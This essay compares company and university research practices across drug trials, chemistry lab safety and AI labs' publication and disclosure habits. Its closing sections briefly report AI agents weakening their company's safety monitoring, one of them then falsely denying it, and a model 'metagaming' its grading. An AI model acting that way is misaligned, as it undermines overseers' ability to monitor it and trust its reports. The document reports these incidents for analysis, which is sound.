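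A company can follow the rules of a drug trial and still produce a flattering result. It might compare its drug with a weak rival, or with a low dose of a good one. It might run the trial for six months when the side effects take two years to appear. It can also measure many outcomes and report the best. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of seeming to work on any one measure, and a trial includes ten unrelated measures, the chance that at least one looks good is about 40%.

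Sponsors have also had some control over publication. A 2005 survey of American medical institutions found that most no longer let sponsors suppress unwelcome trial results, but many let them influence publication in other ways (Croasdale, 2005, *Drug trial agreements called into question*).

A more innocent explanation for part of the gap is that companies may mostly pay for large trials when they already expect a drug to work, while public funders choose questions that are still open. The review's senior author called its evidence "definitive", but Cochrane graded it as moderate for results and low for conclusions. Some industry bias is likely, but 27% is probably not a precise measure of it.

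### Trial registration

Medicine tackled selective reporting mainly by making researchers commit in advance to how they would judge a trial. A 1997 American law led to ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where researchers describe a trial and name its primary outcome, the one result that will decide whether the treatment worked. Major medical journals later refused to publish trials that researchers hadn't registered beforehand.

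In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), part of the NIH. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on. Researchers had registered all of the later trials in advance, but none of the earlier ones.

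Some of the obvious explanations don't account for this startling drop. Researchers compared treatments with placebos about as often in both periods (60% and 64% of trials). Company involvement can't easily explain it either, because companies had given money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made positive results more common.

In 12 of the 25 registered trials, the treatment showed a significant benefit on a heart-related measure that wasn't the primary outcome. If those researchers had been allowed to choose the primary outcome after seeing the results, nearly half the trials could have looked like successes.

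Still, the study can't prove that registration caused the change. Every early trial was unregistered and every late one was registered, so anything else that changed around 2000 could be responsible. Ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit. The institute had also become more closely involved in running the trials. Registration probably explains a good part of the 49-point drop, but the drop is too large for registration to be the only cause.

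These were publicly funded trials, many of them run by academics, so if registration did expose a problem, university researchers had been choosing flattering outcomes too. They can also be slow to report results. A Yale group studied trials led from major American academic centres and found that researchers had published only 29% of them within two years of completion and had posted results on ClinicalTrials.gov for 13%, according to the trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials.

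Not everyone followed the new rules, either. *Registration of published randomized trials*, which pools 19 studies, estimates that researchers had registered only 25% of the trials published in 2005 and 52% of those published in 2015.

### Theranos

Theranos, a Californian start-up, said it could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. By 2014 investors valued it at about $9 billion, although it had published almost no peer-reviewed evidence that its technology worked. John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor who studies the reliability of research, pointed out the lack of evidence in a medical journal early in 2015. That October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Theranos ran most of its tests on other companies' machines. In 2016 the company voided two years of results from its own device, and in 2022 a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding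 investors.

Theranos held many patents, so it could have published more without simply giving its inventions away. It also escaped the review that a new drug would have faced, because American regulators generally didn't require approval before a laboratory sold tests it had designed and ran itself. Its wealthy investors and famous board of directors were poor substitutes for experts with access to the evidence, though one fraud is little basis for judging how often companies deceive people.

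### What carries over to AI

Patents probably protect AI companies less than they protect drug companies. A drug patent can cover a particular molecule, and anyone who sells a copy has to do it in public, but a rival could read about a method for training a model and use it inside a private data centre without the inventor finding out. Frontier AI companies also lack the secure monopoly that Bell had. They have more to lose by publishing than either Bell or a drug company did, so they are unlikely to be as open.

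Secrecy also has different consequences in the drug and AI industries. A drug company may hide a good deal from the public, but in the United States it must show the Food and Drug Administration its trial data before it can sell a new drug. No American law requires an AI company to prove to a regulator that a model is safe before release, so when the company withholds a test result, outside experts may never have seen it.

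Medicine's lesson about sponsored research applies fairly directly to AI. A company that tests its own model chooses the benchmarks, the rival models and the number of attempts, so it can report the best combination without inventing any results. A company could also adopt medicine's practice of registering trials by naming its safety tests, and the scores that would count as failing, before it ran them. Checking results can be much easier in AI than in medicine, because a heart trial takes years, while an outsider with enough access to a model can repeat many tests in days.

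The surveys of biologists suggest that researchers' secrecy may depend on what they own as well as who funds them. A professor with a company grant may be no more secretive than anyone else, but one who has founded a start-up has a personal reason to be. By the same logic, AI company employees who hold shares would have a stronger reason to stay silent than if they only earned a salary. This is a guess, because the surveys didn't include anyone who worked for an AI company.

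Biology's record may also lead us to expect too much harm from commercial AI research in one respect, because AI companies have resources that universities badly need. Yue (2023), in *I, Google*, studied 3,965 AI researchers who held university and company posts at the same time, and compared the papers each person wrote with their university team and their company team. Company involvement raised a paper's citations by 12% to 44%, depending on the method. At top AI conferences, papers with company involvement averaged 115 citations and other papers averaged 38, but Yue attributes most of that larger gap to companies hiring stronger researchers.

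Researchers might save their best ideas for the company team, which would make the estimate too high. The estimate also covers only work that companies allowed researchers to publish. Yue also found that company involvement moved people towards topics such as language processing and away from problems in medicine and physics. Companies can therefore improve the AI research they publish while narrowing what gets studied.

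If AI companies became more open, the mice and the Bell patents suggest that newcomers would gain most and would try things the owner hadn't. But Bell's telephone competitors got little from free patents while Bell controlled the customers. Similarly, a university or start-up that learned exactly how a company had trained its best model would still need the computing power to use the method.

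## Are company laboratories safer or less safe than university ones?

Company laboratories appear to be more careful than university ones in chemistry, one of the few sciences in which researchers have compared the two directly.

### What researchers report doing

Imke Schröder of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and colleagues compared survey answers from 991 researchers in American universities, 133 in government laboratories and 120 in companies. UCLA summarised the results in *Survey results link role of principal investigators to lab safety* (2015). Ménard and Trant (2020), in *A review and critique of academic lab safety research*, give the main percentages:

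| Share of researchers who reported | Universities | Government | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistently wearing a lab coat | 66% | 73% | 87% |
| Consistently wearing eye protection | 61% | 76% | 83% |
| Assessing the risks before an experiment | 18% | 36% | 43% |

The low figures for risk assessment may partly reflect what people counted as an assessment, since a chemist who thinks through the hazards before starting may not call it that. With only 120 company researchers, the 43% could easily be off by nine points, but the 25-point gap is too large to be due to chance.

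Other explanations are harder to rule out. Nobody observed these people at work, and Ménard and Trant point out that people tend to overstate their good behaviour. Company researchers may overstate it more, because their employers can discipline them. Some of the academics may also have been doing less dangerous work, and Schröder and colleagues found that academics were more likely to wear protective equipment when they thought their laboratory was risky.

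Safety in university laboratories seems to depend a great deal on who runs them. Among junior academics whose supervisor did not actively support safety, 72% had seen or suffered at least three major injuries, compared with 36% of those whose supervisor actively checked on safety. This doesn't prove that supervision prevents injuries, since people who have seen several accidents may judge their supervisor more harshly.

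### The UCLA fire and the Texas Tech explosion

In December 2008 Sheharbano Sangji, a 23-year-old research associate at UCLA, was drawing about 53 millilitres of tert-butyllithium, a liquid that catches fire in air, into a 60-millilitre plastic syringe. The plunger came out, the liquid set her clothes alight, and she died of her burns eighteen days later. *University of California Los Angeles, Investigation Report* (Baudendistel, 2009), written for California's workplace safety agency, found that Sangji was not wearing a lab coat and that UCLA had not trained her to transfer the chemical. UCLA knew that its researchers often worked without lab coats, and it had failed to report two earlier accidents that injured people who weren't wearing protective equipment.

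Sangji had previously spent a few months at a company, Norac Pharma. By Norac's account, it issued her five lab coats, had her watch her supervisor do any new work before she tried it, and never let her work without more experienced chemists present. Her case allows a rare comparison of how a company and a university treated the same chemist. However, Norac was describing its own conduct after her death, and it had never given her a chemical that ignites in air.

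In January 2010 a graduate student at Texas Tech University lost three fingers when an explosive compound detonated. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion*, the professors in charge had set a limit of 100 milligrams, but only by word of mouth, and none of the students the Board interviewed knew of a strict limit. No rule required the injured student and a junior colleague to ask a professor before making more, and they made about 10 grams, a hundred times the limit, so that one batch would be enough for all their tests.

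About three years earlier, another student in the same research groups had made 30 grams of an explosive by mistake. The student who later lost his fingers was in the room. The professor immediately divided the explosive into safer amounts, but nobody reported the near miss outside the groups.

The Board also blamed the way Texas Tech divided authority. Safety inspectors often found violations, but they could not close a laboratory, and professors often left the problems unfixed. Some professors thought inspections hindered their research, and said they could not "babysit" their students. The Department of Homeland Security, which funded the work, set no specific safety conditions until after the explosion, when it demanded written procedures and a review by outside experts.

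*A new approach for explosion accident prevention in chemical research laboratories* (Fukuoka and Furusho, 2022) found a similar pattern in an explosion at the University of Hawaii. Metal equipment had given off sparks several times the day before the explosion, and nobody had investigated.

The National Research Council's *Safe Science* (2014) traced safety failures in university laboratories to the structure of universities. It compared a professor to the owner of a small business, and university leaders to a mayor, who can send inspectors but doesn't run the business. Students depend on their professor's good opinion, so they may avoid asking about safety, and they soon leave, taking their experience with them. Academics' freedom, which lets them open up new lines of research in the model by Aghion and colleagues, also lets them ignore safety inspectors.

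### The claim that university laboratories are 11 times more dangerous

In a 2013 letter to the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News*, three industry executives said government statistics showed that researchers were 11 times more likely to get hurt in an academic laboratory than in an industrial one. They called the facts "unequivocal". Trade publications repeated the figure, including Lab Manager in *Safer Science*.

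The executives had actually compared the injury rate for all staff at American colleges and universities with the rate for all staff at Dow Chemical. The university figure included groundskeepers and dining-hall workers, and may have left out injured students. Backus (2016) explained in *Source of the OSHA statement*, a message to a mailing list of laboratory safety specialists, that Dow was among the safest companies in its industry. Measured the same way, DuPont and Corning, whose executives had also signed the letter, would have looked three to five times more dangerous than an "industrial lab". At Backus's university, the laboratories had a much lower injury rate than the campus as a whole.

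An older claim that academic laboratories have 10 to 50 times as many accidents as company ones seems to come from one specialist's estimate, based on surveys of a few chemistry departments in the 1980s. In a reply headed *Source of the OSHA statement*, Kemsley (2016) wrote that there were no reputable public statistics on laboratory accidents. Chemjobber (2016) reported in *There are no available national statistics about injury and illness rates* that the magazine where Kemsley was an editor added a correction to the letter that August.

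The data don't show that universities are safer either. Ashbrook (2015), in *Laboratory Injury Rate Reference*, found that only four of 18 American laboratory deaths on a memorial list covering ten years happened at universities. But comparing the risks would also require knowing how many people worked in each kind of laboratory and for how long. Prpich and Unnerstall (2022), in *Translating Industrial Lab Safety Practices to Academia*, also write that academic laboratories have fewer serious accidents, and suggest this is because their experiments are smaller and less frequent.

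Better records would help only if people reported their accidents. In the studies that Ménard and Trant reviewed, 25% to 38% of laboratory staff had been in an accident they hadn't reported to their supervisor. A university that persuaded everyone to report would look more dangerous. Scientists' own impressions are a poor substitute for records. Scientific American's *Safety Survey Reveals Lab Risks* describes the international survey from which Schröder and colleagues took their American data. Of about 2,400 scientists, 86% thought their laboratory was safe, yet just under half had suffered some kind of injury.

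Company researchers therefore probably take more precautions, but nobody knows whether they have fewer accidents.

### Why companies take more precautions

A company manager can order a chemist to stop work, and more senior managers can hold that manager responsible if the chemist carries on. Prpich and Unnerstall add that industrial researchers work alone less often, and that companies use reports of near-misses to find problems before anyone gets hurt. Their chemical engineering department at the University of Virginia had been receiving about three reports of accidents and near-misses a year.

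The law is also stricter with companies. *Laboratory Safety Guidance*, from the federal workplace safety agency OSHA, quotes the employer's duty to protect "his employees" from recognised hazards, but many graduate students are not legally employees. Texas had not extended workplace safety law to staff at public universities, so Texas Tech's chemical safety plan was voluntary. California had, but the law didn't prevent the UCLA fire. *UCLA Fined in Researcher's Death* (Kemsley, 2009) reports that the state fined UCLA $31,875. UCLA had given the professor in charge $3.2 million to set up the laboratory.

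An accident can cost a company far more than a fine. A fire may destroy equipment and halt production, an injured worker may be away for months, and insurers usually charge larger employers more after costly claims. The company can also penalize the responsible manager with a smaller budget or a missed promotion. In a university, the student suffers the injury and the central administration pays most of the bills, while the professor who runs the laboratory may lose very little.

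### Can an organisation install a safety culture?

In the 1980s researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants that had very few serious accidents even though a small mistake could kill many people. They called these high-reliability organisations. According to later work in this tradition, staff in such organisations treat a small failure as a warning about the whole system, and in an emergency the person who knows most takes charge, whatever their rank. Texas Tech missed such a warning when its professors dealt with the 30 grams of explosive and told nobody else.

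The research mostly covered organisations that had already succeeded, so it may have left out others that had the same habits and failed. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that some systems are so complex, and their parts so closely connected, that accidents are bound to happen however good the staff are.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) warns AI developers against relying on isolated safety practices, because safety depends on the whole system of people, organisations and incentives. Texas Tech, for example, had a written safety plan from 1997, regular inspections and a training course. But chemistry students didn't have to take the course, and the professors in charge of the explosives research hadn't read the whole plan.

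One can take this warning too far, because organisations have to start somewhere. The Virginia department began opening its seminars with a two-minute talk about safety, and Prpich and Unnerstall noticed that people became more willing to ask questions, though this is only the department's impression of itself. Its earlier safety programme, once strong, had faded as the professors who supported it retired or moved on.

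### Harm to the company and harm to outsiders

Chemistry is an imperfect guide to AI because a laboratory fire mostly hurts the people and property inside the laboratory. An AI model can harm people who have never dealt with its developer, even without an accident at the data centre, for example when someone uses it to help carry out a cyberattack.

Suppose a precaution costs *c* and lowers the chance of an accident by *d*, and the accident would do harm worth *H*. Society gains from the precaution if *dH* > *c*, but a company that expects to pay for only a share *s* of the harm saves money only if *sdH* > *c*.

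For example, suppose that delaying a product costs $50 million and lowers the chance of a $20 billion accident by one percentage point. The delay prevents $200 million of expected harm, so it is worthwhile overall. A company that had to pay for all the harm would delay, but one that expected to pay a tenth of it would release the product on time, because waiting would reduce its expected costs from an accident by only $20 million. The delay would make financial sense only if the company expected to pay for more than a quarter of the harm.

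An AI company could end up paying for only a small share of the harm its models cause. Victims may be unable to trace the harm to a particular model, or a court may blame the person who misused it. A company also can't pay out more than it is worth, so its share shrinks as the damage grows beyond that amount.

The same reasoning fits chemistry. University professors decide how much risk to take, but their students suffer most of the injuries. Chemical companies face more of the consequences when their own workers get hurt, but fewer when the harm is outside the plant. One reader of Chemjobber's post remarked that academic laboratories hardly ever pollute groundwater with PFOA, an industrial chemical. DuPont, whose executive had signed the letter about dangerous universities, released PFOA from a plant in West Virginia for decades, and it reached local drinking water. In 2017 DuPont and a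 company it had spun off agreed to pay about $670 million to settle thousands of lawsuits. This is one case, from a factory rather than a research laboratory, but it shows that a company with a good reputation for workplace safety can still do serious harm to its neighbours.

Companies that have to pay for the harm they cause may still be careless, because managers may misjudge the risk. Kroll and colleagues describe how business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on a new subsystem in its 737 MAX. Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem's success in a military tanker was enough evidence, and didn't tell pilots about key differences. Fatal crashes followed, and the whole fleet was grounded for well over a year. In terms of the formula, Boeing bore a large share of the harm but had underestimated *d*.

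People can also be careful when their mistakes would mostly harm others. Air traffic controllers, for example, protect strangers very well. But news of a plane crash spreads within hours, and public investigators work out who was at fault. Many harms from AI would be harder to notice and trace.

AI companies should therefore be most careful where they would bear the loss themselves: in keeping their services running, protecting customers' data and guarding their model weights against theft. They will probably be less careful about harm that falls on people who aren't customers, takes years to appear or would cost more than the company could pay. An overall rating of a company's safety practices could hide this difference, because a high score for security might offset low scores for other precautions.

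None of this suggests that universities would protect outsiders better if they trained the most powerful models. Professors would bear just as little of the harm, and fewer people would have the authority to stop them. They would have less to gain financially from an early release, but they would still have a reason to hurry because scientific credit goes to whoever publishes first.

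## What do AI companies publish, and what do they hold back?

AI companies publish much less about how they build their models than they did in 2017, and much more about the dangers they have tested for. The change is easy to see in a 2017 Google research paper, OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, and the September 2026 system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A system card is a company's own report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards, usually published at release.

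### From research paper to system card

The Google paper introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's large language models. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave other researchers almost everything they needed to build one. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) covered a far more capable model in far less technical detail:

| | Transformer paper, 2017 | GPT-4 report, 2023 |
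|---|---|---|
| Design | Every layer, with equations | "Transformer-style" |
| Size | 65 million parameters (small version), 213 million (large) | Withheld |
| Training data | Two named public collections of translated sentences | Some public data, some licensed |
| Hardware and time | Eight Nvidia P100 chips, for 12 hours or 3.5 days | Withheld |
| Training settings | All the main ones | Withheld |
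| Code | For training and testing the model | For running tests only |

"Attention Is All You Need" (2017) gave enough detail for readers to check how much computation the training took. Vaswani and colleagues multiplied the training time by the number of chips and by the 9.5 trillion operations a second that each chip could sustain. Eight chips running at that rate for twelve hours, or 43,200 seconds, perform about 3.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations, which matches the figure in the paper. The paper also listed design changes that had made the model worse, so other teams didn't have to try them.

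The GPT-4 report covers the model's abilities at length, including its score in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam. OpenAI said it left out other details because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. It had also cited safety in 2019, when it released an earlier model, GPT-2, in stages. For GPT-4, OpenAI didn't explain which reason applied to which detail, so readers couldn't tell which omissions were safety precautions and which protected trade secrets. It planned to share more with outside advisers who could help it weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

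One result in the report is only half disclosed. OpenAI wanted to predict how well GPT-4 would do before it had finished training. It trained small models, using at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power, and fitted this formula to them:

*L*(*C*) = *aC<sup>b</sup>* + *c*

*L* is the model's error at the end of training, and *C* is the computing power used. The prediction was very accurate, but OpenAI didn't publish the values of *a*, *b* and *c*, and its graph shows computing power only as a fraction of GPT-4's. Other researchers learned that such predictions work, but they couldn't repeat this one.

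By 2026 the leading companies were writing at length about safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how its answers will be graded or rewarded. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised it and listed the changes in a dated log, a faster and franker correction than most journal papers get. The company clarified which tests it had written after training the model, and added that a lack of observed failures doesn't prove the model reliable in other settings.

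Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are two versions of one Anthropic model with different safeguards. Their *System Card* (2026) runs to more than 200 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong. But Anthropic shares little about how it makes its models. It released Mythos 5 earlier that year, and *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists that model's parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

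*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) explains why the details companies withhold matter to researchers. When a new model does better, researchers can't tell whether the company improved the method, chose better data or just spent more on training. When a model behaves more safely, they can't tell whether it learned to or whether the company only changed the hidden instructions it receives with each request. Such instructions are much easier to remove than learned behavior.

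### Why secrecy pays

Patents give AI companies little protection, because a rival can copy a training method in private. Applying for a patent also helps the rival, since the patent office normally publishes the application, including the method, after 18 months. Software methods have been harder to patent in the United States since 2014, when the Supreme Court ruled that running an abstract idea on a computer doesn't make it patentable.

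Suppose a new training method saves $100 million on each large model, but its inventor can prove only one in 20 cases of copying. If the inventor recovers the full saving in each case it proves, a rival that copies the method can expect to pay $5 million for a $100 million saving, so the inventor would do better to keep the method secret.

Google patented parts of the transformer, but OpenAI, later one of its main rivals, built GPT on the design (the T stands for "transformer"). "I don't think anybody's paying Google for that," Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, told the journal *Science*, in an article that the blog Roughly Daily reproduces.

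*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) includes copyright claims among the legal risks that may also lead companies to withhold details about their training data. A company that published a full list of the books it had used would give evidence to anyone who wanted to sue. OpenAI publishes a *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers the types and quantities of data, but does so under the European Union's AI Act.

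Secrets still leak when people change jobs. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, cites figures from the data company Zeki showing that a quarter of the researchers and engineers who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. A contract can forbid them to take documents, but they will remember which ideas worked. Secrecy therefore probably delays rival companies by months. Universities can't match the salaries and may wait much longer, so secrecy does most to exclude people who would have checked the work without competing with it.

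### Start-ups that publish nothing

In July 2026, John Ioannidis, the Stanford professor who had questioned Theranos, and his colleagues posted a preprint on how much AI start-ups publish. It covered all 317 AI companies that had been "unicorns", private companies valued at more than $1 billion, between 1998 and 2025. The team counted papers on which a company researcher was the first or last author, which usually means the company led the work.

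The study found 2,077 papers from the companies, of which 1,389 were peer-reviewed and 688 were preprints. More than half of the companies had none. The top 5%, or about 16 companies, received over 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40%. OpenAI had roughly 4,500 employees, but only eight of its researchers had written five or more of the papers.

Together, the unicorn start-ups led about one in 1,000 of the AI papers published in 2025. Stanford HAI put the share for all of industry at 11.5% in 2024, but that figure includes Google, Microsoft and Meta, which are older, publicly traded companies and not unicorns. It also counts papers that company researchers contributed to but didn't lead.

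Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, objected that the preprint didn't count blog posts or technical reports, where many AI companies now announce their research. Ghosh thinks that where a company publishes matters less than whether it releases enough code, data or weights for others to check and build on its work.

The objection is fair. A company could release a model's weights with a long technical report on its own website and still score zero. Some of the 317 may have little to publish because they build products on other companies' models. The preprint is good evidence that most AI start-ups stay out of the scientific literature, but weaker evidence that they are secretive. Still, readers have little way to check a result that a company announces in a blog post without the code, data or weights.

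Abdalla thought the findings reflected what companies are for, telling *Science*, "It's not the company's job to advance science, right?" That view matches Dasgupta and David's theory, although Google and others did advance science for years, partly because it helped them hire.

### DeepMind's new rules

Before ChatGPT, big technology companies attracted academics with higher pay and the promise that they could keep publishing. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reports that once the race to sell AI products began, the top AI companies started asking employees to keep their achievements secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing research papers.

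Google DeepMind's publication rules are the best-documented example. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, that the company had tightened its internal vetting of research papers (described in The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). Some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI (AI that produces content such as text and images) had to wait six months before publication. Work that revealed valuable techniques or exposed weaknesses in Google's products had also become harder to publish. DeepMind replied that it was still committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to research.

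A six-month wait is not unusual in science, where about 20% of the university biologists in Blumenthal's survey had delayed a result for longer than that. But AI moves faster than biology, and six months may be enough for a company to use a method in its next model before anyone else reads about it. The limits on papers about product weaknesses are more worrying, because delaying those papers doesn't protect an invention.

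Gans, Murray and Stern's theory predicts that researchers who care about publishing will leave a company that restricts it. Zeki's figures seem at first to support this. DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that the decline had coincided with the tighter rules.

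But there are better explanations for the departures. Current and former DeepMind employees mentioned rivals' pay, low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. More of the people who left went to Anthropic than anywhere else, and Anthropic keeps its own training methods secret, so most of them can't have moved in order to publish more about how to build models.

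### The end of the AlphaFold team

AlphaFold, DeepMind's best-known contribution to science, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. Working out a protein's shape in a laboratory can take months or years. DeepMind put more than 200 million predictions in a public database. Two of AlphaFold's creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

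In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team. Most of the people who wrote the original papers had moved to other work within the past year, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. Some had joined projects connected with Gemini, Google's main AI model, and others had gone to genomics, nuclear fusion or Isomorphic Labs, a drug company with the same owner. Zeki found that 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 named authors had left DeepMind altogether. Jumper had gone to Anthropic.

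DeepMind told *Scientific American* that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier and that the database and prediction server were still available. In *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, Randolph found outside scientists fairly relaxed about the breakup. John Moult, a biologist who co-founded the contest that AlphaFold had dominated, called the decision "not surprising". He said DeepMind had picked a problem on which it could clearly show success and had then succeeded. Scientists still struggle to predict how proteins change shape as they work or how other molecules will bind to them, but DeepMind never set out to solve those problems.

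The scientists could stay calm because researchers outside DeepMind had already reproduced and extended much of the work, which they could do largely because DeepMind had published it. But DeepMind published less readily over time. It published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* in May 2024 without the code, which it released for academic use only after scientists had complained for six months.

### Open weights and the Transparency Index

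Several Chinese companies release their model weights, which most leading American companies withhold. In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, one of the strongest open models up to then. Ioannidis and colleagues also found that Chinese start-ups consistently published more papers than American ones. Heath (2026) reported in *The AI frontier is closing* that researchers and executives at a San Francisco meeting a few weeks earlier worried that a few closed laboratories were collecting too much of the talent, computing power and data.

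A company that is behind has less to lose by giving its model away, and it may gain users and goodwill. Moonshot and its competitors might well become more secretive if they took the lead. Meta already seems to have become less open. It built its reputation in AI on open-weight models called Llama, but it didn't publish a technical report for its flagship Llama 4 in 2025.

Open weights also leave a lot undisclosed. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their data, models and effects on society. It gives one point for each piece of information that a company discloses. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest edition, covers 13 companies, five of which release the weights of their main model:

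| Company | Score out of 100 | Main model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Open |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Open |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Open |
| Meta | 31 | Open |
| Alibaba | 26 | Open |
| Mistral | 18 | Closed |
| xAI | 14 | Closed |
| Midjourney | 14 | Closed |

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) places Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba in a middle group with an average score of 36. It suggests that the big companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to seek a high one. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, perhaps because business customers ask harder questions before they buy. IBM was the only company to give enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its training data.

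The index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, partly because the researchers rewrote the questions and raised the standard for several of them. The share of companies that agreed to fill in a report about themselves also fell, from 74% to 30%. Companies that fill in the report tend to score higher, so the index partly measures how much effort they put into the report.

But some companies did stop disclosing things. AI21 Labs published its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its overall score is now the third highest. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) recounts that Google was so late with its report on Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers complained it had broken a public commitment. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, got no points for basic information about their models, such as size and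 design.

### Safety research

Companies still publish a good deal of safety research, and other researchers use it. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares five AI companies with six leading American universities. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classes 1,178 of them as safety or reliability research.

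Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for this work than any of the universities did. This counts in the companies' favour, since they published the work voluntarily.

Their topics were narrower, however. Company research was mostly about alignment, which means getting a model to behave as intended, and about testing models before release. Research on bias came mainly from universities. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for subjects where a model in everyday use could do serious harm. These are some of their counts, which divide each paper among its authors' institutions:

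| Subject | University papers | Company papers | University papers per company paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 | 2.3 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |
| Influence on users, such as persuasion and flattery | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |

Companies did relatively well on accuracy, which customers notice and complain about, but much worse on misinformation, which mostly harms people other than their customers. This is roughly what one would expect of a company that bears only part of the harm its product does.

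The numbers are small, though, and a keyword search will miss papers that use other words. The data also leave out system cards and one of OpenAI's most cited papers. Universities published little on these subjects too. All the high-risk areas together made up 6% of their papers, compared with 4% for companies. None of the papers on influence, whether from universities or companies, covered addiction to chatbots or emotional attachment to them. University researchers are less able to study these topics because companies hold nearly all the records of how people use the models.

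Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a belief among many safety researchers that the worst danger comes from the model itself rather than from how people use it. Both explanations could be true. Someone who seriously expects AI to escape human control would study alignment first, regardless of who funded the work.

Nobody can count the safety research that companies finish and never publish. Strauss and colleagues found signs that published AI research fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, before the *Financial Times* reported the new rules. Their count covers every topic, so it doesn't show whether safety research fell too. A company may hold a study back because it would make a product look bad, or because turning an internal memo into a paper takes weeks and a team under pressure to help with the next model may not have time. University researchers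 also leave disappointing results unpublished, but they lose credit by doing so, while a company researcher whose managers have already read the memo may lose nothing.

### Test results

AI companies disclose more about safety tests than about almost anything else. On the day it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that this was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

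Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and companies can monitor it for signs of bad behaviour. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) examined what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed about this. With GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI became the first developer to report, as part of an ordinary release, how much reading the reasoning helps a monitor.

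A published score is of limited use without the method behind it. Wan and colleagues found that companies often gave too little detail for others to repeat their tests. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. If a model was trained on the questions, a high score may only reflect memorized answers. OpenAI had been more careful in 2023, when it disclosed in the GPT-4 report that parts of one well-known benchmark had been mixed into the training data by mistake and excluded that benchmark from the results.

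System cards also come out when a company releases a model, which is too late for models the company is already using internally. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that companies increasingly use very capable models internally to automate AI research, with little outside oversight. They want companies to disclose what these models can do, what they are used for, what safeguards apply and who is in charge of them. Some of this information could help rivals or hackers, so they suggest sharing part of it privately with regulators. For now, the public may know least about a company's most capable model during the months when only its staff can use it.

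### Incidents and mistakes

By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its AI agents, which are models that can carry out a series of actions on a computer. Most of the cases dated from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). A few days later, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought the agents might have been too persistent but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

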